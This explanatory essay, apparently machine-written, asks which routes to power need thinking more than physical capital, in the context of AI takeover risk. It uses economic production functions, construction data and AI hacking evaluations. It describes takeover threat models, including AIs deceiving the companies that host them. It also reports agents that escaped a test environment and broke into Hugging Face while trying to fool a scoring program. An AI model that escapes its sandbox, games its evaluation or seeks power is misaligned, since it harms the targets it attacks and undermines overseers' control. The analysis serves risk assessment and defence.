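# Which routes to real-world power need thinking more than physical capital

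## The question and where it comes from

People turn intelligence into power by many routes, which differ in how much time and capital they also need. A skilled team can plan and carry out a break-in to a computer network in hours, using rented computers. A chip factory takes years and billions of dollars to build, however clever its designers are. Trading, persuasion, drug development and robot-building fall somewhere in between, and each needs a different mix of thought, equipment and time.

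The mix of thinking and physical capital that a route needs matters more now because thinking is getting cheaper. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, conservatively estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. The cost of factories and laboratories isn't falling that fast. If a person or an AI system could do far more thinking than its rivals but had very little physical capital, which routes could it take early, and which would be closed to it for years?

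Anyone planning defences needs to know the order in which the routes will open as well as what they are, because defences take time to build and a government that prepares for every route at the same pace will be late for the ones that open soonest. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) illustrate the time pressure by imagining the technological and political history of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to reply to Khrushchev's ultimatum. They expect any real acceleration to be fastest in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and slower where experiments are expensive or long, as in drug development. Human decision-making and institutional schedules would hardly speed up, and most defences depend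 on both.

### Power, thinking, capital and feedback

A *route* is a way of turning thinking into power. *Power* is the ability to change what happens in the world against the resistance of others. Resistance matters when comparing routes because a method that works only while nobody objects may stop working once somebody does. Other writers define power differently. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, follows earlier work in treating power as whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of goal, with money as the obvious example. Bales also distinguishes power over people (getting them to do what they otherwise would not) from the power to do a broad range of things.

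*Thinking*, or cognitive labour, covers planning, analysis, design, writing, coding and negotiation, whether a person or an AI does it. *Physical capital* means machines, buildings, laboratories, vehicles, power plants and computer chips. The division is a little untidy because an AI cannot think without chips, so no route is entirely free of capital. But an actor can rent chips by the hour and switch them from one task to another, which is much harder to do with a vaccine plant.

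*Feedback* is the information an actor gets from a trial and the time it takes to arrive. *AI as Normal Technology* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) illustrates this with two examples. AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving produced better data, but this took over two decades because every round had to happen on real roads and safety limited how far each round could go beyond the last.

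### Who the actor might be

The routes to power open to an actor depend on what it already owns. An AI system acting on its own starts with the least. It has no legal identity, bank account or hands, and somebody else can switch off its hardware, but it can do an enormous amount of thinking. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes a "powerful AI" that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields, runs as millions of copies and works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body, but it can do whatever a remote worker can, including ordering materials, giving people instructions and operating existing robots or laboratory equipment through a computer. *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's later essay on the dangers of such AI, starts from the same definition.

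A small group using AI has things that an AI acting alone lacks, such as passports, bank accounts and people who can walk into a building. Its weak point may be access to the AI. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists the relevant factors: who can use an advance, how much it costs, how much memory it needs, and how far the best systems are ahead of the cheapest. If only a few companies can afford to run a capability, far fewer groups could use it than if it fit on a desktop machine.

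States already own factories, laboratories, armies and power stations. Extra thinking makes this capital more productive, so a route to power that needs a lot of capital and would take a lone AI many years could be available to a state much sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore treat a takeover by the people who control superintelligence as a separate danger from a takeover by the AI.

These categories overlap. Bales points out that AI systems already trade stocks and operate military drones, in practice or in prototype. A system in such a role controls capital from the start, regardless of who owns it.

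### Superpowers and sheer numbers

The usual starting list is the six "cognitive superpowers" that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, said would help an AI take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8* (2014), Katja Grace's summary of the relevant chapter for an online reading group, gives the purpose of each. Intelligence amplification lets the AI improve itself. Strategising helps it achieve distant goals despite opposition, and social manipulation helps it win support and escape human control. Hacking lets it steal hardware, money and infrastructure. Technology research gives it military force, surveillance and space transport. Economic productivity lets it earn money to spend on the takeover.

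Bostrom counts a skill as "super" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. An AI need not begin with all six superpowers, since one that is very good at AI research might build itself the social skills it lacks. The list includes little about what each power needs besides thought, and those needs differ greatly. Hacking needs a network connection, while technology research aimed at military force needs laboratories and then, usually, factories.

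In a review that Grace quotes, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to the step from intelligence to power. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their dominance. Davis answered that a much larger increase earlier in evolution had no such effect. He suggested that a supercomputer might be to a human as an elephant is to a mouse. One reader in the same discussion attributed the huge growth in human capability over the past 20,000 years to accumulated culture, since intelligence had changed too little to explain it. Another replied that Stone Age people had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never managed. Both observations are consistent with intelligence bringing power slowly until tools and knowledge accumulate. An AI would start with what has already accumulated, or at least the part that people have written down.

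Later writers moved away from the single story of a superintelligence that escapes and takes over. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) argued that focusing on one scenario makes people miss the alternatives and invites the fair complaint that the scenario has too many burdensome details. Sotala proposed thinking in terms of "A or B or C", where any one path would be enough. That shifts attention from how clever the whole system is to what a particular path requires.

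Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) makes the argument without superintelligence. Karnofsky assumes AI systems with roughly human abilities and no bodies, and considers what they could do through numbers alone. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so Karnofsky estimates that whoever trained the first one could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and roughly 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the same chips.

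Karnofsky grants that humans could hinder the AIs by trying to shut them down, but expects the AIs to find human allies who would rent property and servers for them, or to deceive the companies whose machines they run on. He argues that people would worry about a vast population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet, and should worry just as much about disembodied AIs.

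Karnofsky stipulates that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and coordinate to do it, and he defers explaining why. He calls it "hard to say" how quickly such a population could make money or develop technology. Although the AIs begin with no physical capital, several of the endings require a good deal of it, in the form of factories, robots and military equipment. One ending mostly does not, because AIs that had broken into enough computer systems could disable or take over equipment that people had built and paid for.

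### What limits intelligence

Amodei's essay is about benefits, chiefly in medicine and economic development, but it offers the most useful tool for comparing routes. In economics, the marginal return to an input is the extra output from one more unit of it when everything else stays fixed. An air force short of planes, for example, gains little by hiring pilots. Amodei proposes asking the same about intelligence for each task: "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?" The answer depends on what else the task needs, and Amodei names five limiting factors.

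- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace. Where each experiment builds on the one before, the waits add up to *serial time*, which extra workers cannot shorten.
- **Need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them. A superintelligent physicist might do little better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
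- **Intrinsic complexity.** In a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, small errors grow exponentially, so a huge increase in computing power buys only a slightly longer forecast.
- **Constraints from humans.** A new drug has to pass through clinical trials that the law requires, however good its design.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information costs a minimum amount of energy.

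The human constraints apply differently when the actor is hostile. Amodei has in mind a well-behaved AI that respects the law, and he notes that an AI that broke the law would bring the discussion back to risks. Legal limits mostly don't restrain a hostile actor, but police, security teams and armies actively oppose it. Biological limits, such as how fast cells divide, stay the same.

Amodei also expects other factors to limit intelligence heavily at first, but less over time as it is used to get around them, with physical laws as the exception. For example, intelligence could be used to develop laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments, or to design an instrument that collects missing data. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* reaches a similar view of hard mathematical limits in computing: a very capable AI probably would not break them, but might well undermine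 the assumptions that make them relevant to a given system. Defenders therefore cannot assume that a route slow enough to be safe this year will stay that way.

### Two extremes, and who stands near them

Amodei rejects two positions. The first is that superior intelligence would build on itself and transform the world within seconds or days. The second is that data and social factors already limit how fast progress happens, so better-than-human intelligence would add very little.

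Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-known writer near the fast end. The strongest argument on that side is that AI could learn more efficiently than people do. Estimates of how many experiments a problem needs come from human science, and in the 2008 essay "That Alien Message" Yudkowsky argued that a much better reasoner could learn far more from each observation than human scientists do. In the forum discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a commenter replying to Amodei asks how anyone could be confident that most of the bottlenecks in his essay can't be sped up or avoided. The question is fair, but it shows only that the limits might give way, not that they would all do so within days. Better inference reduces the number of experiments but doesn't shorten the ones that remain. Genewein and colleagues, who think AI progress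 might keep accelerating, still describe superintelligence as "neither omniscient nor omnipotent".

Few people are fully at the slow end. Amodei mentions the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias as people who have raised the concern but probably don't fully hold it. Narayanan and Kapoor are nearer to it on speed, though they compare AI to electricity and expect profound effects over decades. Their strongest reason is that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) argues that a system cannot overcome those limits by improving its own design. Electricity is a good historical example. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, it barely showed in the productivity statistics, because the gains came only when owners rebuilt their factories around production lines and reorganised the work.

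Believers in rapid change answer that the precedent may not apply to AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which compares the two camps, reports their argument that advanced systems could solve their own deployment problems and learn on the job, which dynamos could not do. It also gives their favourite statistic, that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such figures. They note that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

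Much of this dispute has little bearing on the question of power, because it concerns people who want to use AI openly and lawfully. Regulation, liability and the slow reorganisation of firms hold them back, but somebody breaking into a network does not need any customer to change a workflow. Narayanan and Kapoor also expressly leave military AI out of their analysis. The other obstacles they describe do hinder an attacker, especially slow feedback from the physical world and practical know-how that nobody has written down, but these matter far more on some routes to power than on others. Slow adoption also weakens defence. Their own example of an institution that cannot modernise is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the plain harm of not replacing it.

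## How to measure a route's dependence on equipment, time and experiment

A hundredfold increase in thinking could transform one route to power and barely change another. Economists express such differences with a production function, a formula that gives the output of an activity from the quantities of its inputs. A common version with two inputs is

Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)S^r)^(1/r)

where Y is output, K is physical capital and S is thinking. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much capital matters at the start. The number r sets how well one input can stand in for the other. Economists usually convert r into the *elasticity of substitution*, which equals 1/(1 − r). If the elasticity is 0.5 and machines become 10% dearer relative to thinking, firms use about 5% fewer machines per unit of thinking.

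A delivery company probably has a fairly high elasticity, since better route planning lets it run fewer vans. Surgery has a low one, since a surgeon needs an operating theatre however long they spend planning the operation.

### A hundred times the thinking

Suppose an actor starts with one unit of capital and one of thinking, weighted equally (a = 0.5), so that output is 1. Thinking then rises to 100 while capital stays at 1.

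At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and the formula becomes Y = 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/S). With K = 1 and S = 100, output is 1/0.505, or 1.98, so a hundred times the thinking roughly doubles output. Infinite thinking removes the second term and gives exactly 2. At an elasticity of 1, r is 0 and the formula would divide by zero, but as r approaches 0, output approaches the square root of K × S, which here is 10. At an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5 and output is (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30.

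| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the thinking | With 100 times | With unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

When the elasticity is well below 1, most of the gain from more thinking comes early. At 0.5, the first tenfold increase in thinking adds 0.82 to output, and the next adds only 0.16. An actor in that position has little reason to think harder and a strong reason to get more machines. A small addition to capital raises output by half its amount at the start and by twice its amount once thinking is unlimited, so additional capital becomes four times as valuable to the actor.

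### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, argue that a low row of the table is closest to reality. Their model divides production into many tasks. People or machines can do each task, and either can fully replace the other. But the tasks are poor substitutes for one another, and they set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. If every task except one had infinite output, total output would be no greater than the output of the remaining task. They call a task that limits output in this way a "weak link".

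Charles Jones gives an everyday example of the argument in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). People have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide what to calculate. Jones's lecture slides for the same work include two more examples, the faulty O-ring that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger and the chip-making machines built by the Dutch firm ASML.

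The best evidence Jones and Tonetti offer is the share of American business income that goes to the owners of computers. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have bought so much more of it as its price fell that its share would have grown. The share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computers are everywhere. An elasticity of substitution below 1 implies such a fall. The data probably miss most of the recent spending on AI data centres, which may have pushed the share up again.

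Jones and Tonetti also cite estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour. A review of many studies found an average of 0.3, while more recent papers put it at 0.4 to 0.5 or at 0.5 to 0.7. These estimates cover all labour, including lifting, driving and cooking, rather than thinking alone. They also come from economies in which the balance between capital and labour shifted gradually. Nobody has observed an economy in which thinking increased a hundredfold while the machines stayed the same, so the bottom rows of the table remain possible for some activities.

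One reply to the weak-links argument is that elasticities rise when firms have time to redesign production. At first, a firm can only add thinking to its existing process, but given a few years it can hand whole tasks to machines, drop steps or change the product. Jones and Tonetti accept this, and in their model the elasticity between capital and labour is higher than 0.3 once the division of tasks can change. They also estimate that if American businesses had stopped giving new tasks to machines in 1950, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (the growth that extra capital and labour do not explain) between then and 2023 would have been lost. The estimate is less reliable than it looks because it relies on asking ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each year, a step that Jones and Tonetti call "heroic".

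Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the gap between the two groups to the argument about weak links. For example, Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts annual growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, mainly because it predicts earlier automation.

This dispute only partly applies to an actor seeking power. A whole economy has to produce food, housing, transport and everything else, so every weak link holds it back, while a hostile actor can choose one activity with few weak links. If the actor is also in a hurry, the relevant elasticity for any route that depends on factories is the low one that applies before anyone has had time to redesign production.

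### Separating thinking from physical work

Growth models usually count cognitive and manual work together as labour, but here they need to be separated. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, do this with the formula above. Their S combines human and AI thinking, and their K includes computers and robots as well as ordinary machinery. They conclude that once AI can do all essential thinking, physical capital becomes the bottleneck and its share of income gradually rises towards 100%. But they assume that the elasticity between K and S is below 1, so their result isn't evidence that it is. If the assumption is correct, their result implies that the owners of the machines gain.

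In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Bara (2025) separates cognitive from physical tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines struggle with things people find easy, such as walking and handling objects, and do well at things people find hard, such as mathematics. In Bara's numerical example, replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as replacing an hour of cognitive work. Computing power in the example grows by about 22% a year, and machines take over the cognitive work after 11.5 years and the physical work after about 92.

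The 80-year gap is the time computing takes to grow ten-million-fold at that rate. If computing doubled every year instead, the gap would shrink to about 23 years. Growiec and colleagues cite a doubling time of six months for the computing power devoted to leading AI models, which would bring the gap below 12 years. Bara calls the inputs rough estimates, and they support the order of events much better than the dates.

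### How much faster a project can go

An actor comparing routes cares about how soon each one produces results as well as how much it produces. Suppose thinking takes a share p of a project's duration, and everything else, such as building, shipping, growing cells or waiting for a permit, takes the rest. If thinking becomes instantaneous, the rest still has to happen, so the project can go at most 1/(1 − p) times faster. Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program can run with extra processors.

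If thinking takes up 20% of a ten-year project, instantaneous thought would cut the project to eight years, a speed-up of 1.25 times. If thinking takes up 90%, it would cut the project to one year, a speed-up of 10 times.

Very fast thinking saves most of the time that infinitely fast thinking would. If thinking becomes 100 times faster, the second project takes 1.09 years. In the first project, going from thinking 10 times faster to thinking infinitely fast saves only about ten weeks over eight years.

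The rule assumes that the remaining work stays the same, but better thinking can reduce it. If the eight years consist of eight year-long experiments, and a better designer would need only two, the project shrinks to two years. Faster thinking alone could not do that. So the number of experiments has to be measured separately from their length.

### Five readings for every route

The formulas need numbers that nobody has for hacking or persuasion. An analyst can usually find more basic information, and five measurements cover most of it.

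| Reading | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Cost of equipment to begin | The least physical capital an actor must control, owned or rented, before its first useful trial |
| Time per trial | The wait between starting a trial and knowing the result |
| Trials in sequence | How many trials must wait for the result of the one before |
| Checking without touching the world | Whether a proof, a software test or a simulation can settle whether an idea works |
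| Ceiling | The most the route can yield before markets, defenders or physical limits stop it |

A route's serial time is the time per trial multiplied by the number of trials that must be run one after another, so twelve month-long trials take a year. Extra equipment can sometimes shorten it, because an actor with many laboratories can test dozens of variants in each round and may then need fewer rounds. This substitutes capital for time, so it doesn't help an actor who has little capital.

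An actor that can check results on a computer needs only computing power to discard bad ideas. This probably raises the return on thinking more than anything else, because it replaces slow trials with fast ones. Often, though, it can replace only some of them. A simulation is only as good as the measurements behind it, and an engineer who trusts one may avoid nine physical trials out of ten but still need to run the tenth.

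The ceiling on a route's power has to be measured separately because the production function handles it badly. At an elasticity of 1 or more, the formula lets output grow without end, which no real market or army does. Computer chess has a low ceiling even though it needs only chips. A game takes moments and the computer knows for certain who won, so AlphaZero could learn chess in hours, but the best chess player in the world has almost no power over anybody. Nuclear power has a higher ceiling, since a reactor's owner controls a city's electricity supply, but a reactor costs billions of dollars and takes six to eight years on average to build from the first concrete, according to Sustainability by Numbers' *How long does it take to build a nuclear reactor?*

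Adding the readings up into a score would be a mistake, because a route that needs ten year-long trials in sequence will take a decade even if its equipment is cheap and checking is easy.

### How much capital industries use

Official statistics are most useful for measuring the cost of equipment, though they need careful reading. A common measure is capital's share of an industry's income. Jones and Tonetti give averages of 20% for American retail, 35% for private business as a whole, 43% for motor vehicles, 47% for publishing (which includes software) and 57% for agriculture. The weight a in the production function equals this share at the starting point. At an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited thinking can multiply output by at most 1/a, which is 5 for retail, a little over 2 for publishing and 1.75 for agriculture.

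Ranking industries by capital intensity wrongly puts shops ahead of software companies in how much they could gain from extra thinking, because most of the labour in a shop is physical and much of the capital in a software company is not. American statisticians count computer programs, artistic works and research as capital, alongside machines and buildings (Uechi, 2024, *Determining a proportion of labor and equipment to achieve optimal production*). Uechi compared the cost of equipment and intellectual property with the cost of labour in 19 industries from 2000 to 2020 and found low capital intensity in 12 of them. That doesn't show that those 12 depend mainly on thinking, since restaurants and care homes also use a lot of labour, but not mainly for thinking.

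Capital per worker is a poor guide to the minimum capital a newcomer needs. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which reproduces data from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, values the fixed assets of construction firms at $489 billion and those of securities firms at $321 billion. Construction employs about 8 million Americans and securities firms a little over 1 million, so capital per worker is very roughly $60,000 in construction and $300,000 in securities. Yet a trader can start with just a laptop, which is far less equipment than a builder needs to put up a tower. The mismatch arises partly because these accounts assign assets to their owner, so a crane that a builder rents counts as the leasing company's. The average also includes whatever prosperous firms have accumulated, such as their headquarters.

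The trend over time is more informative. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private Business Sector* (2025) tracks capital intensity, meaning the services of capital used per hour of work. The index rose from 47 in 1987 to 115 in 2024, or to about 2.4 times its 1987 level. American businesses used more capital per hour even though software improved over those decades.

### How long building takes

Most physical capital is buildings. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* (2025) gives $35.9 trillion for private business assets in the United States at the end of 2024, including $21.2 trillion of structures. Construction time therefore limits any route that needs new plant.

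Koeva Brooks (2000), in *The Facts About Time-to-Build*, collected newspaper and trade-journal reports on new factories that publicly traded American companies were building. The average lead time was around two years in most industries. Only 9% of the firms delayed or abandoned their plans. Larger plants generally took no longer than smaller ones.

Later data give a similar typical figure but a much wider spread. Fernandes and Rigato (2025), in *K Wasn't Built in a Day*, followed more than 100,000 Indian projects, from steel plants to irrigation canals. Among completed projects, the median time from announcement to finish was 2.5 years, but one in ten took 10 years or more. A project that cost 100 times as much took about 2.3 times as long. The Census Bureau's *Average Number of Months from Start to Completion* shows the same effect of size in the United States. American factories finished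 in 2024 and 2025 took an average of 11.3 months from the start of construction, but those costing $100 million or more took 27.7 months. Koeva Brooks may have found no effect of size because listed companies announce few small plants.

Better computers have not made construction much faster. According to the Census Bureau, private nonresidential building projects in the US took 7.6 months on average in 2002–03 and 8.2 months in 2024–25. The average for projects worth $5 million to $10 million fell from 14.7 months to 13.6, but after two decades of inflation that sum buys a smaller building.

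Planning comes before any of this, and it is the part that thinking might shorten. *On Commercial Construction Activity's Long and Variable Lags* reports that planning an American commercial building takes about 1.5 years on average, and that roughly a third of projects are abandoned during planning. Construction then takes another 17.6 months for commercial projects worth $10 million to $100 million, according to the Census Bureau. If planning consisted entirely of thinking, p would be about one half, and instantaneous thinking would double the speed. The true limit on the speedup must be lower, because planning includes waiting for permits and finance.

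Money can speed up construction. Crews worked around the clock to build the Pentagon during the Second World War and finished ahead of the original schedule. It cost $63 million instead of the budgeted $35 million. Fernandes and Rigato found that Indian firms whose banks cut lending started fewer new projects but finished existing ones faster, apparently because they needed the income sooner. Building times are therefore partly a choice, and a state at war or an actor with plenty of cash could build faster than average.

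Even so, when one step speeds up, another tends to become the bottleneck. For AI companies, that bottleneck is increasingly electricity. Electrical Contractor's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center* reports that a grid connection took 12 to 18 months in 2022 and now takes four years or more, and that large transformers alone take two to four years to arrive.

### Stealing and breaking

All these figures come from firms that produced lawfully, buying land, obtaining permits and paying for their machines. For hostile actors, the capital costs and building times are best read as what the lawful route requires, and an actor willing to break the law may need far less. Somebody who gains control of a working data centre skips the construction and the wait for a grid connection, and needs only the means to get in. The yardstick therefore counts the capital an actor must control, regardless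 of who built it.

Destruction can take even fewer resources, and here the weak-links argument favours the attacker. Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because damaging one link can badly harm everything that depends on it. In the production function, with an elasticity of 0.5 and both inputs starting at 1, a builder must add nine units of one input to raise output by 82%, while an attacker can reduce output by 82% by removing only 0.9 units.

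Neither stealing capital nor destroying it gives an actor everything that building it would. Owners notice theft and try to take their property back, often with a government's help, so the thief has to defend stolen capital or use it quickly. Somebody who wrecks a factory can't produce anything with it afterwards, and gains power from the damage mainly if they can threaten more of it or only need a rival weakened for a while.

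## Software: breaking into computers

Breaking into a computer network lets an attacker take control of machines that someone else built and paid for. The attacker works over the internet and has nothing to ship or assemble. They need skilled people or a capable AI model, some rented computing, and time. Besides control of the machines, they gain data, money, and credentials, which are the passwords and digital keys that open other systems.

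Attackers also learn quickly. A computer usually responds to a request within seconds, so an attacker soon knows whether an attempt has worked. A failed attempt uses up almost nothing, while a failed chemistry experiment uses up materials and often weeks of work. Much of the software that companies run is free or can be bought, so an attacker can install a copy and practise on it in private. A working method is easy to reuse. Anyone who finds a flaw in a widely used program can try to exploit it at every organisation that hasn't yet fixed it, whereas a second factory costs about as much as the first.

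The low price depends on capital that other people own. AI companies have spent billions of dollars on data centres and training models, and an attacker who rents a model pays only to use it, as long as the company doesn't notice and close the account. Failed attempts also risk discovery, which can hurt an attacker far more than the computing bill, but many tests of AI hacking leave that risk out.

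### The British government's tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, tests AI models' hacking ability by having them attack simulated company networks called cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack across about 20 machines. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that this would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The network is weakly defended, and the model begins with a foothold inside it.

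Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the 32-step hacking test, in April 2026, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that this version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6. The later version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial controls, in 3 of 10 attempts.

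AISI also tracks the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which could complete 16-minute tasks about 80% of the time on a fixed budget. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. AISI can no longer measure such models precisely, because they succeed at nearly all of its longest tasks.

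Extra thinking still improved the models' results at the largest budgets AISI tried. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per run on a range, and expected that more tokens would have taken the models further. In terms of the production function, no other input had yet become the bottleneck.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates a research company that follows much of the standard security advice. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, reviewed the design, and AISI planted no weakness for the models to find. On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 runs. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The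 median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, but its median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the fullest list of conditions that made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. Automated security software protected the machines, but no person or AI responded to intrusions. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most real organisations use. A mistake in its set-up also let the models reach protected machines without first breaking into the outward-facing ones.

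Other conditions made success harder. The models had no human help, and AISI thinks that a bigger budget or better supporting software might have improved their results. The simulated company also lacked the old, half-forgotten systems that make many real networks easier to break into.

Of these conditions, the absence of defenders probably matters most. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, gave the model a 100% average on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws. The model scored only 52% on evading detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and did not succeed against fully hardened targets. OpenAI's models had improved at breaking in but barely at hiding, so an alert security team might have caught some of the runs that succeeded on Zero Energy.

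### How quickly cheap models follow

A company can enforce safeguards only while it controls access to its model. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so users can strip out its safeguards. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model at hacking in mid-2026, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025, open-weight models were mostly six to ten months behind closed ones.

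Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. An attacker could run the DeepSeek model about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs wouldn't necessarily get the attacker further, because repetition helps little if a model always stalls at the same step, and DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far through The Last Ones than the other two models.

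OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. If the gap stayed at four to seven months, open-weight models would match it between March and June 2027. That range is only an extrapolation, and AISI cautioned that its measurements do not predict whether open-weight developers can reproduce jumps as large as those of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents broke into a real company with real defenders, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets online. OpenAI had been testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, some of which may have been impossible to solve. The agents got out of their test environment, reached the internet and attacked the company, none of which OpenAI had intended. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that it had not planned to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

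Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions between the early hours of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July, according to *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. That is an average of one every 22 seconds. Fortune (2026) reports that most of them failed, but together they gradually opened a way in. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents entered the company's working systems on 11 July and were removed on 13 July, so they were inside for roughly two and a half days.

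The attack was fast partly because the agents copied one another. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations that studied the agents' records, found that about 700 agents joined the attack. One agent worked out a way to get data from Hugging Face, and within hours hundreds of others were using the same method (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

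The agents reached some internal datasets and several credentials, and moved through several groups of internal machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and datasets, and its published software was clean. The company detected the intrusion with an AI system that sorts through security alerts, then fixed the original flaw, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials.

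AI also helped Hugging Face reconstruct the attack from its logs in hours, a job that usually takes days. The commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards could not distinguish a victim from an attacker, so the company ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had made the intrusion public, and OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents the next day.

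The case is better evidence of how fast AI agents can break in than of how much damage they can do. According to METR and Redwood Research, the agents were mainly trying to learn how the ExploitGym scoring program worked so that they could fool it. Fortune quotes a Hugging Face employee who found that the agents had issued destructive cloud commands only in a mode that simulates their effect. An attacker trying to cause harm might have done a great deal in two and a half days, but few attackers could run hundreds of agents on a leading AI company's computers.

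GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the intrusion but never solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range. That suggests some real companies are easier targets than the range, although the research prototype led the attack rather than Sol. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer. In most cases they used basic methods.

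### Access and lasting control

Hugging Face ended the intrusion by cutting off the agents' access, and most owners can do the same by disconnecting a machine, restoring it from a backup and changing the passwords. To keep control, an intruder has to stay hidden or choose a victim that can't disconnect without serious harm. Disconnecting is much harder for a hospital, for example, than for a company whose website can go offline for a day.

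Disconnecting a machine does not recover data the intruder has already taken, and stolen money, including digital currency, is often hard to get back. Breaking into computers therefore gives an attacker information and money more reliably than lasting control of machines.

Defenders vary widely in how fast they react. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran the same test attack on a government services body and a water company at the same time. Staff at one took the affected machines off the network in 2 to 20 minutes, according to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026). Nobody responded at the other, where the testers read the security team's email to check whether anyone had noticed them.

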